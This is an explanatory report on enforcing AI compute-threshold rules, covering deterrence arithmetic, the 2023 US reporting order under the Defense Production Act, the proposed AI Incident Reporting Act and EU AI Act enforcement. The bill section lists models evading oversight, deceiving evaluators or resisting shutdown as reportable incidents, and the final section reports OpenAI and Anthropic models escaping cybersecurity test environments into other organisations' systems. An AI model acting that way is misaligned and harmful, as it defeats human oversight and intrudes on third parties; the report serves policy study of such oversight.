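# Enforcing rules on AI computing power: reporting duties, cloud restrictions, shutdown orders, fines and personal liability

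## What enforcing a rule on computing power involves

Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI model. Training compute is usually measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and the largest training runs take more than 10^25 of them. Since 2023, several governments have adopted or proposed rules that impose legal duties on developers whose models exceed a set amount of training compute, called the compute threshold. These duties can include notifying an authority, testing the model for dangerous abilities or reporting accidents. The European Union set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, while American rules have mostly used 10^26. Companies that train models above such a threshold are known as frontier developers, though the exact definition varies by law.

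Enforcing a duty is harder than writing it down. A regulator has to learn that a developer crossed the threshold, find out whether it met its duties, and be able to make it comply if it did not.

### Why regulators count compute

More training compute tends to yield a more capable model, which can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it goes wrong. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) concede that tests of a model's abilities are a better guide to risk, but they still prefer compute as the trigger for legal duties because it is easy to use. Anyone with the hardware records can calculate it. Developers have to budget for it before training starts, so a duty can begin before the model exists. An outside data center operator can check it without seeing the developer's secrets. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms.

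The H100, a chip that Nvidia designs for AI work, has a theoretical peak of nearly 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, and about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second is a good result on a large cluster. At that speed a run of 10^26 FLOP takes

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

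On 100,000 chips, the run would take 29 days. The cloud provider Nebius raised its list price for an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour on October 1, 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). At the new price, the run would cost a little over $310 million. A customer that large would negotiate for a lower price, but would also pay for failed experiments, which this figure excludes. A run at the European threshold needs a tenth as much computing power, so it would take about three days on the same chips and cost about $31 million.

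According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), only a few companies can afford frontier training, and only once or twice a year. Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that because there are so few frontier firms, a government can see what they are doing without adding much staff or expertise.

### Three places to apply force

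The developer is the obvious target for enforcement because it holds the records and the model, employs the people who made the decisions, and bears most of the duties in existing law. It also has the most reason to understate how much computing power it uses.

Many developers rent computing power in a cloud provider's data centers. The provider knows who the customer is and how many chips the customer is using, and it can end the service. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that enforcement through providers works best for large, identifiable customers with long training jobs. Requests to run a finished model arrive in huge numbers, often from other programs, and a provider learns much less from each one. A provider also has no control over a developer that owns its own data centers.

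A government can also enforce rules further up the supply chain, through chips. Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use for frontier training, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, so a government with influence over either company can reach nearly everyone who trains at this scale. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* suggests making access to the newest chips conditional on accepting oversight. But a refusal to sell affects next year's training runs, while the chips already in a developer's data center keep working.

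All three depend on training staying concentrated in large clusters. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that if developers learn to split a training run over many small clusters, each below the size that regulators monitor, they could produce a dangerous model without any site attracting attention. The paper's listed remedies are to limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, lower the size at which monitoring begins, have internet providers watch for telltale data transfers, and use intelligence agencies. Lowering the size threshold would make monitoring more intrusive, and a competent evader might disguise the transfers.

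### The tools, from reporting to personal liability

Compelled reporting, the mildest tool, is a legal duty to give the regulator information, with a penalty for failing to report or reporting falsely. It needs a clear definition of what to count. It also needs a second source of information, because without one the regulator can't tell a developer that concealed a training run from one that had nothing to report. Regulators have mostly lacked such a source. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the regimes it surveyed rely on developers' own compute figures, with no independent technical means of checking them or discovering undisclosed runs.

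An outside audit of a developer's compliance can fill part of that gap. Auditors need the right to see records and question staff, enough skill to understand a training log, and an income that does not depend on pleasing the developer. They are also expensive. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) worry that developers would trim their computing totals to stay just under a threshold, and that regulators would then use scarce experts to check the arithmetic, with no gain in safety.

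A cease order is a binding command to stop training, releasing or using a model. An official needs legal authority to issue it, a finding of danger or breach that can survive a challenge in court, and a recipient who is able to obey. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) once it has published them. For this reason, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, suggests a lower threshold for such open models. An emergency order, issued quickly and for a limited time, also requires an official willing to decide on incomplete evidence.

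The civil penalty comes next. It is a fine that requires no criminal conviction and often grows with each violation or day. The regulator has to prove the breach, the fine has to be large enough to deter the company, and the company has to have assets that a court can seize.

Personal liability, the most severe tool, imposes a fine, ban, damages award or prison term on an individual. The authorities must show who decided what. They must usually also show what that person knew or should have known, unless the law imposes strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. Large companies spread decisions over many people, so personal liability works better where the law makes a particular officer responsible in advance.

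This ranking is by legal severity, and a ranking by financial cost can differ. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, ended November 2026 with about $50 billion in annualized revenue, according to a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). That figure adds income from current subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, so it reflects the pace of business at one moment, not a year's actual sales. It comes to about $137 million a day, so a cease order that stopped all of OpenAI's sales for 30 days would cost it about $4 billion in revenue, far more than many fines.

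### When a penalty deters

Suppose a company weighs a breach purely by its expected cost. It will comply if

p × F > G,

where p is the chance that the regulator catches and punishes it, F is the penalty and G is what the company gains from the breach. Say that skipping a safety test and releasing a model early is worth $200 million, and that the chance of punishment is 20 percent. The penalty then has to exceed $200 million ÷ 0.2, or $1 billion. A fine equal to the gain may sound stern, but it would leave the company $160 million ahead on average. If the regulator can also confiscate the gain whenever it catches the company, the required fine falls to $800 million.

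OpenAI takes in $200 million of revenue in about a day and a half and $1 billion in about a week, so neither amount is extravagant for a frontier developer.

The formula also explains how reporting and audits make harsher tools such as fines more effective, by raising p, the chance of punishment. A fine just above $400 million is enough if p is 50 percent, but it has to exceed $4 billion if p is 5 percent. Real companies also care about their reputation, and may give little weight to a penalty that is years away. G is probably the hardest term to estimate, since an outsider can hardly tell what a few weeks' lead over a competitor is worth.

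Raising a fine stops adding deterrence once it exceeds what the company can pay. OpenAI says it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September 2026, so a regulator could collect a $1 billion fine from it, even though it loses money and has made around $750 billion in computing commitments. But a young company that has spent everything except $100 million on one training run can lose only that $100 million, even if the fine is $1 billion. At a 20 percent chance of punishment, its expected cost is only $20 million. Even the largest developers could not pay a fine that matched possible harm in the trillions. To deter companies beyond what they can pay, the regulator has to raise the chance of detection or punish individuals, who can lose their careers or their liberty as well as their money.

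A fine also comes only after the breach. This is acceptable when money can fully compensate the victims, but it helps little if a thief has copied a dangerous model or an attacker has used one to start an epidemic. Fines do little to deter a developer that sincerely believes its model is safe, because it doesn't expect to cause any harm it could be punished for. Preventing irreversible harm therefore depends mainly on tools that work beforehand: reports before training begins, audits during training, and cease orders. These tools are easier to use because a developer can estimate its compute in advance.

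### The case against compute thresholds

Enforcement achieves little if the threshold picks out the wrong models, and many critics think it increasingly does, partly because AI development is becoming more efficient. Ball estimates that algorithms improve by around 400 percent a year, on top of falling compute prices. A fixed threshold that caught only the most advanced models when legislators wrote it will later catch ordinary ones from much smaller firms. A model of any given ability will also need less and less compute, and may fall below the threshold.

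Developers also now gain a good deal of capability outside pre-training, the stage the thresholds were designed around. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it, and this took roughly 99 percent of training compute when legislators first adopted the thresholds. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which had learned through further training to reason at length before answering, and which did better the more compute it had for each answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to the smaller o1-mini, which outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP in training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise treats pre-training compute as a weaker proxy than it used to be, because later training and compute at the time of use now matter more. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that would take 10^26 FLOP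 of training in a model that answers in one pass might take 10^24 in one that makes up the difference with compute while running. The threshold laws in Ansari's survey impose no duties on the compute a model uses while running.

Even the method of counting training compute is open to dispute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include compute used to generate artificial training data, or work that a developer repeats after a crash. Pistillo and Villalobos, in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), found that European law probably counts fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, while the American executive order of 2023 left the matter unclear. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually adds about 1 percent. That was reasonable in 2024, but by mid-2025 industry observers put all training after pre-training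 at 10 to 20 percent of the total and expected the share to grow. An ambiguity that large gives a developer facing a large fine a reason to contest it in court.

Defenders reply that a threshold should only decide whom the regulator looks at. Heim and Koessler would use it as a first filter, with tests of the model itself determining what the developer must then do, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) reaches much the same view. This answers the complaint about harmless models fairly well, since a needless notification is a small burden. It is a weaker answer for dangerous models trained with too little computing power to meet the threshold. It also doesn't defend proposals that make the threshold a ceiling on training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds such ceilings proposed at levels from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and a badly placed one bans a safe model or permits a dangerous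 one.

The other common response is to let regulators change the threshold. The European Commission can amend the EU threshold, and the 2023 executive order gave the US Secretary of Commerce a similar power. There are reasons to move it in either direction. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, as Heim and Koessler explain, while evidence that the models above it are harmless, or a growing number of small firms subject to it, is a reason to raise it. Some have proposed a threshold in "effective compute", which would correct for progress in algorithms much as economists correct prices for inflation, but Pistillo and colleagues report that there is no agreed way to calculate it. They also cite estimates that improvements after training can have the same effect as using 5 to 30 times the original compute, and mention setting the threshold below the level of real concern as one way to allow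 for this. A fixed timetable for review may matter as much as the formula. They cite a study which found that US federal agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a clear interval for doing so.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. Its duties could then extend to all of the company's models, and to dangers that don't come from any single model, such as careless handling of a powerful algorithm or sabotage by an employee. They expect this threshold to need updating less often, because the leading companies change more slowly than their products. *The California Report*, however, describes generic developer-level thresholds as generally undesirable at present.

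The choice of trigger makes little difference for the largest developers, since they exceed both thresholds by a wide margin. It matters for a smaller company that rents 10^26 FLOP for about $310 million and spends little else, because it would meet the compute test but not the $1 billion spending test. A spending test raises its own disputes about what counts as AI research, but spending appears in accounts that outside auditors may already examine. The two approaches can also be combined, as Ball and Ramakrishnan allow, so that one large training run brings a company under the law and the duties then apply to everything risky it does.

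## The US order that made developers report large training runs, 2023 to 2025

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from frontier developers. Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, so the administration relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era statute that lets the president collect information from American industry. Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. By then the Commerce Department had surveyed the companies and drafted a permanent reporting rule, but it never finalized the rule.

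### Who had to report, and what

The order's text in the Federal Register (2023) covered companies that developed, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that excel, or could easily be modified to excel, at tasks that pose a serious security risk, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. The order also set compute thresholds to apply until Commerce wrote its own. A model counted if its training used more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. At the H100 rental price used earlier, a run of 10^23 operations costs about $310,000, which a well-funded university laboratory could afford.

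Developers had to describe their current and planned training runs and how they protected them from intruders. They had to state who owned and held the model weights and how they protected the weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous, and explain what they had done about the problems. Until the government issued guidance on such tests, companies had to report the results of any they had already run on biological weapons, hacking, manipulation of events and self-replication, so a company that had not tested for these abilities had no results to report.

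The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. A cluster counted as large if it was in a single data center, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. That is roughly the capacity of the 100,000 H100 chips in the earlier example.

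### How a defense statute became a reporting power

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to mobilize industry for war. Section 705 lets the president require any person to provide information and reports, keep records, allow inspections of their premises and testify under oath. The information must be necessary or appropriate for administering the Act, but the president has discretion to decide whether it is. A 2003 amendment confirmed that the power covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Officials must first define the purpose and scope of an inquiry and make sure that no federal agency already has adequate data.

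A 2012 executive order had already given this power to the Commerce Department, which passed it to its Bureau of Industry and Security, the office that also administers export controls. The bureau still had to connect AI models with national defense. It pointed out in the Federal Register (2024) that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already use AI. The government therefore needed to know whether American companies were producing suitable models, whether the models were reliable, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. The bureau wanted the red-team results because adversaries might use such models to develop weapons. The Act's definition of national defense supports this argument because it includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure.

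If a company ignores a subpoena, the government can ask a federal court to order compliance, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. Courts can also issue injunctions against violations of the Act. Willfully breaking section 705, or a rule made under it, is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. That fine is small for a large developer, since OpenAI takes in $10,000 of revenue about every six seconds. A general sentencing statute allows higher fines for companies, and knowingly lying to a federal agency is a separate felony. A frontier developer would probably worry more about contempt and prison than about the fine. But prosecutors would have to prove that someone acted willfully, and section 705 has no civil penalty for lesser failures.

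### A survey and an unfinished rule

The bureau sent a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, said companies would have to share their safety data every time they trained a new large language model (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024, *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*). By July the government had published almost nothing else about the requirement. In September the bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and that all or virtually all models then in use had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The duty therefore applied at first mainly to future models and existing hardware.

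That month the bureau proposed to make reporting permanent. Each quarter, a company would have to notify the bureau by email of any plans for the next six months to train a model with more than 10^26 operations or to acquire a cluster above the threshold. The bureau would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to fill in an incomplete answer and 7 days to clarify an unclear one. A company with no further activity would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row. The bureau estimated that reporting would take all companies together 5,000 hours a year, or about two months of one employee's time at each of 15 companies.

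The draft also closed some gaps in the order. It counted fine-tuning as training, which the order had left unclear. It dropped the requirement that a cluster's machines be in a single data center, which matters if developers spread a run over several sites, but it raised the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits per second. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to the compute thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank.

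The comment period closed on October 11, 2024, three months before the order was revoked. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as not finalized.

The revocation did not change section 705. The bureau still surveys industries, and in November 2026 Newsroom America carried the announcement of a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities on obstacles to additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing. A president could order AI reports again without asking Congress, as long as the Act remained in force.

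Congress has to keep renewing the Act. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and a lapse in October and November 2025. In August 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) listed the next expiry date as September 30 and described a bill to extend the Act by five years. The Trump administration was still invoking the Act in October, when it announced it would use the Act's funding to raise fuel production, CBS News reported in *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026). A short lapse may matter little for reporting, because section 705 keeps the power to collect information in force for two years after the Act is no longer in effect.

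### Can a production law support standing oversight?

Republican officials, libertarian commentators and industry lobbyists questioned whether the order was legal. Opponents argued that a law about production could not justify restrictions, and that AI was not a national emergency. Bullock and colleagues, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, find both arguments weak. Section 705 does not require an emergency. They regard safety testing as part of making a sophisticated product, as machining its parts is. The bureau had also used the section to study security before. Its 2018 survey of suppliers for the C-17, a military transport aircraft, has more than ten pages on spending for physical and cyber security. A reporting duty also restricts very little, since a company that answered every question could continue training as planned.

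The opponents have a better argument from history. The bureau's past surveys described an industry at one moment, whereas the 2023 order required reports indefinitely. The bureau had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. When Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush objected that collecting industrial data under section 705 in peacetime would intrude on the owners and employees of American businesses. Bullock and colleagues concede that using the section so aggressively in peacetime raises troubling questions about executive overreach.

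Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues more broadly that presidents of both parties have used an ever wider definition of national defense to turn the Act into a general tool for intervening in the economy. His main concern is subsidies, but the argument also applies to reporting. If national defense covers any technology that might affect security, a president can permanently monitor almost any industry without a vote in Congress.

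The government probably had the better argument on the wording alone, because Section 705 authorizes reports and record-keeping without limiting how long they may continue. No opponent had sued by July 2024, and once the order was revoked, courts had no reason to rule on the question.

But even if Commerce had won in court, it would have obtained only information, because section 705 gives it no power to stop a training run or order a safety test. Title I of the Act allows the president to allocate scarce materials and facilities, and Bullock and colleagues consider whether he could reserve chips for developers that meet licensing conditions. They call this unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely, because no president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. The pending renewal bill would make such a plan even harder by limiting Title I to declared emergencies and disasters.

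### What followed in 2026

After the revocation, compulsory reporting continued to develop in the European Union, where regulators can demand information from developers, and in several American states, which now require incident reports. The federal government chose a voluntary approach. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which has no compute threshold. Under the order, federal agencies are to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to the legal news site Mondaq. The final order also disclaims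 any authority to create mandatory licensing or preclearance.

The 2023 order required every developer above the threshold to report, but officials received only the company's account of its own tests. Under the 2026 order, officials can test the model themselves, which gives much better evidence, but only if the developer agrees, so a company with alarming results can legally refuse. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Republican and a Democrat who have drafted a broader AI bill, called the order insufficient and argued that lasting rules need an act of Congress.

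A narrower bill would bring back compulsory reports. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wrote the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9477. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) records its referral to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on June 25. The bill leaves it to the Secretary of Commerce to set "capability or other thresholds" for the models it covers. A developer would have to report within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that one of several things had happened:

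- a model tried to evade human oversight, deceive its evaluators or resist shutdown, unless this happened only in a test designed to provoke it;
- someone stole the model's weights, or came close to it;
- a model showed abilities that could seriously assist cyberattacks or the making of weapons;
- a model, unprompted, showed that it could greatly speed up AI research, with serious implications for security;
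- one of these dangers nearly caused harm, and only luck or other circumstances outside the developer's safeguards prevented it.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) puts the policy goal first among seven dimensions of an incident reporting system. The goal of Moran's bill is mostly learning rather than punishment. Courts could not admit a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and no government could use the information to regulate that developer or bring an enforcement action against it. Officials could still act on a report to prevent harm or enforce the reporting duty, and anyone could use independently found evidence against the developer. This should make companies more candid, but a regulator who learns of recklessness from a report would have to build the case from other sources.

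The penalties for not reporting are much larger than those in section 705. The Secretary could subpoena witnesses, inspect records and impose a civil penalty of up to $2 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counting separately. A report 30 days late could cost $60 million, less than half a day of OpenAI's revenue. At that rate, the penalty would take 500 days to reach the $1 billion needed for deterrence in the earlier example.

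### What unverified reports are worth

Even without verification, compulsory reports give officials early notice. Under the 2024 proposal, Commerce would have learned of large training runs up to six months ahead, at least from honest companies. Because the rule would have covered at most 15 companies, Commerce could have asked each one detailed questions. A duty to report also makes concealment riskier. A developer that hides a dangerous test result may be breaking no law, but if it is required to disclose the result, hiding it is an offense that any employee who knows about it can expose.

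The cluster reports would have given Commerce a rough second source of information about large training runs. A cluster at the threshold, running at 40 percent of its theoretical speed, performs about 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. If its owner reported no large training run, Commerce would know that the owner could have done one and could ask how the chips had been used. The owner might have an innocent explanation, since the same chips can serve customers or run many small experiments. Checking that explanation would require examining the records. Section 705 allows such inspections, but the proposed rule only set out a process for notifications, questions and corrections.

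Inspectors would find it harder to deal with a developer that avoids learning about its own model. H.R. 9477 does not require any testing, and its seven-day reporting period starts only when the developer knows or reasonably believes that something reportable has happened. A careless developer could therefore truthfully file no reports, while the developer that tests most thoroughly would file the most. A reporting law also needs to require testing, so that developers don't benefit from failing to look for problems.

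Outsiders can hardly judge how well the 2024 survey worked, because section 705 generally keeps companies' answers confidential. This protects trade secrets and probably made companies more willing to cooperate, but it also left the order's defenders with no published results to cite when Trump revoked it.

The order lasted less than 15 months. A company that expects the next president to cancel a duty has good reason to delay complying, and an agency has little reason to hire specialists for a program that may soon end. A statute such as H.R. 9477 would be harder to undo, since only Congress could repeal it. But the bill lets the Secretary of Commerce decide which models it covers, so an administration that disliked the law could set the thresholds too high for any model to meet.

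## The EU AI Act: from information requests to withdrawal and fines

The European Union's duties for frontier developers are in a statute, the AI Act, which was adopted in 2024 and can be repealed only by the EU's legislature. The duties of companies that provide general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as those behind ChatGPT, began on August 2, 2025. For a year, the European Commission, the EU's executive, could only discuss compliance informally. Its enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. These powers go beyond the American power to collect information, because the Commission can also examine a model itself, require changes, take the model off the European market and fine the company.

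### The 10^25 FLOP presumption

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect them against intruders and report serious incidents. The harms listed in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

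Article 51 of the Act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, so the Commission does not have to prove that a model above the threshold is dangerous. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, and can then argue that its model is an exception. For a planned run, this two-week period should normally start before training begins.

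The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute, on its own initiative or after a warning from its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. This partly answers the objection that a fixed threshold misses capable models trained with little compute. But the Commission has to notice such a model and justify designating it without relying on the presumption.

### From a question to a withdrawal

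Under Article 88, only the Commission can enforce these duties, and it does so through its AI Office. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, contrasts this with European data protection law, where 27 national authorities share enforcement and have acted slowly.

The AI Office can start an inquiry on its own. Businesses that build products on someone else's model can also file complaints about that model's provider under Article 89, and the Scientific Panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" about a risky model under Article 90. The Office has also opened a confidential whistleblower channel, through which employees could provide the second source of information that the Commerce Department lacked.

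The Commission's mildest formal power, under Article 91, is to request documents and other information. According to a guide on Mondaq, each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

If the answers are not enough, or if the Scientific Panel has raised an alert, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 or appoint experts to do it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, sets out the access the Commission can demand, including to the model's weights, its source code and the servers that host it. Evaluators can also inspect and alter the system while it runs, and can have every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can make the provider turn off any logging of what the evaluators do, which should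 stop the provider from learning the test questions and training its model to pass them. None of this requires the provider's consent, whereas testing under the 2026 American order does.

The same regulation requires the Commission, before appointing an outside expert, to consider any shared ownership, management or staff with a provider, and any contract with a provider in the previous 12 months. This may make it harder to appoint skilled experts. Christoph describes the pool of qualified evaluators as thin, and some of its members work for the developers. For example, KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* identifies the firm Irregular as Anthropic's testing partner. The Commission would have to consider that relationship before hiring Irregular to examine Anthropic's Claude models or a competing model.

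The Commission's strongest powers are in Article 93, which lets it require a provider to meet its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In product law, a withdrawal stops further supply, and a recall also covers products customers already have. Both mean switching the model off for European customers if it runs on the developer's own servers, but neither would affect weights that have already been published.

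Before it requires anything, the Commission can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to deal with the risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and declare that it sees no further grounds for action. EU competition authorities settle many cases in a similar way, without finding that the company broke the law. Commitments can bring results years before a court judgment would, but they need to be precise enough to enforce, such as a promise to cut off internet access during certain tests. The Commission can reopen a closed fining case if the provider breaks its commitments or turns out to have given misleading information.

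In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, even before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the provider must appear at first sight to have broken the law. A provider facing the loss of its European sales might contest this power in court. The regulation cites as its legal basis two paragraphs of the Act, on the arrangements for evaluations and the procedure for fines, and the provider could argue that an emergency ban needs firmer authority.

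All of these measures concern the European market. Article 93 does not mention stopping a training run, although the Commission could perhaps demand limits on one to reduce risk. The Commission also has no staff in California who can switch off a server. If a provider ignores a measure, the penalty under the Act is a fine.

### How large the fines can be

Commentators disagree about the fine for failing to answer a request. Christoph puts the maximum at 1 percent of turnover or €7.5 million, and applies the same figure to a provider that refuses access for an evaluation. The guide on Mondaq says the full 3 percent or €15 million applies. The statute supports Mondaq. In the official text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 101*, there is a single ceiling of 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. It covers four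 kinds of misconduct:

- breaking the Act's rules for general-purpose models;
- failing to comply with a request for information, or answering it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly;
- failing to carry out a measure under Article 93;
- refusing access to a model for an evaluation.

The 1 percent figure comes from Article 99(5), which covers misleading information that companies give to national authorities and to the bodies that certify AI systems. If silence carried a third of the fine for a serious breach, deterrence would be weaker, because a developer with such a breach to hide would do better to say nothing.

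Three percent of a year's turnover is about 11 days of sales. Christoph estimates that it would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent. For OpenAI it would be a little under €400 million on 2025 turnover, according to ZDFheute's *Sorge vor Künstlicher Intelligenz*, and more on 2026 turnover, because the company has grown. By the deterrence formula given earlier, a €400 million fine with a 20 percent chance of punishment deters a breach only if the company would gain less than €80 million from it, and a few weeks' lead over a competitor could easily be worth more.

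A withdrawal can cost much more than a fine. Suppose a company makes a fifth of its sales in the EU, all from one model. If it had to withdraw that model, it would lose as much revenue in 55 days as the largest possible fine would take, and the losses would continue until the order ended.

The €15 million alternative sets the maximum fine for companies with a turnover below €500 million, since 3 percent of their turnover is less than €15 million. This cap is weakest for new companies that spend heavily before they sell anything. A well-funded company with no sales could spend $300 million on one training run and still face a fine of at most €15 million.

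The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, so liability is not strict. It must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, which can run to 50 pages plus evidence. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the misconduct to impose a fine. Each formal step it takes restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time in court. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments", which grow until a company complies, but the four grounds it lists authorize only fines. Unlike under H.R. 9477, a provider that refused to comply would not automatically owe more each day, though the Commission must take the duration of a breach into account.

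Fines under Article 101 apply to the provider, which for a frontier model means the company. The article contains no fine, ban or prison term for the executives whose decisions led to the violation.

### The first requests

The AI Office had said it would continue to rely on dialogue with providers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical dialogues "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not sufficient. The Office used the mildest of those powers three weeks after they took effect.

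The Commission sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*. Mondaq's guide gives the date as August 29. One group of requests concerned safety and security. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, said they included providers of the most advanced models in the world. The questions covered security, testing by outsiders and how companies monitor the use of their models after release. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

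The other group of requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues. The Commission asked them to provide the summaries and explain how they comply with copyright law. Writers, publishers and other rights holders need the summaries to find out whether a developer used their work. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* reports that the Commission confirmed the requests on September 1 without saying which countries the companies were in.

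Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, says the letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU practice, a company may ignore a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for an incorrect or misleading answer. If the Commission requests the information by formal decision, the company must answer, and the Commission can also fine it for an incomplete reply. A decision takes more work to prepare, and the company can challenge it in court.

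This distinction may not protect a provider of general-purpose models. Mondaq's guide explains it in connection with Article 75, which covers AI systems built on a company's own model. Article 101 makes no such distinction and allows a fine for failing to comply with any request under Article 91, so a provider that ignored a "simple" letter would be taking a considerable risk. Mätzler also found the letters less simple than their title suggests, and notes that they include extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk.

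### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026 OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed that models undergoing cybersecurity tests had got out of their test environments and into other organizations' computer systems. In OpenAI's case, the systems belonged to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reports that both companies had briefed the Commission before they went public. The OpenAI incident led to two bills in the US Congress for emergency shutdown orders.

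The companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, Constantin writes, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European organizations and how the companies had changed their risk assessments since. KultureGeek reports that each company received two requests and that the Commission had the replies by November 24. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* points out that it is not public whether these were simple requests or formal decisions.

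In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or in January 2027 if the decision slipped. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would be the formal step toward a fine. At that point, the Commission had not found that either company had broken the Act.

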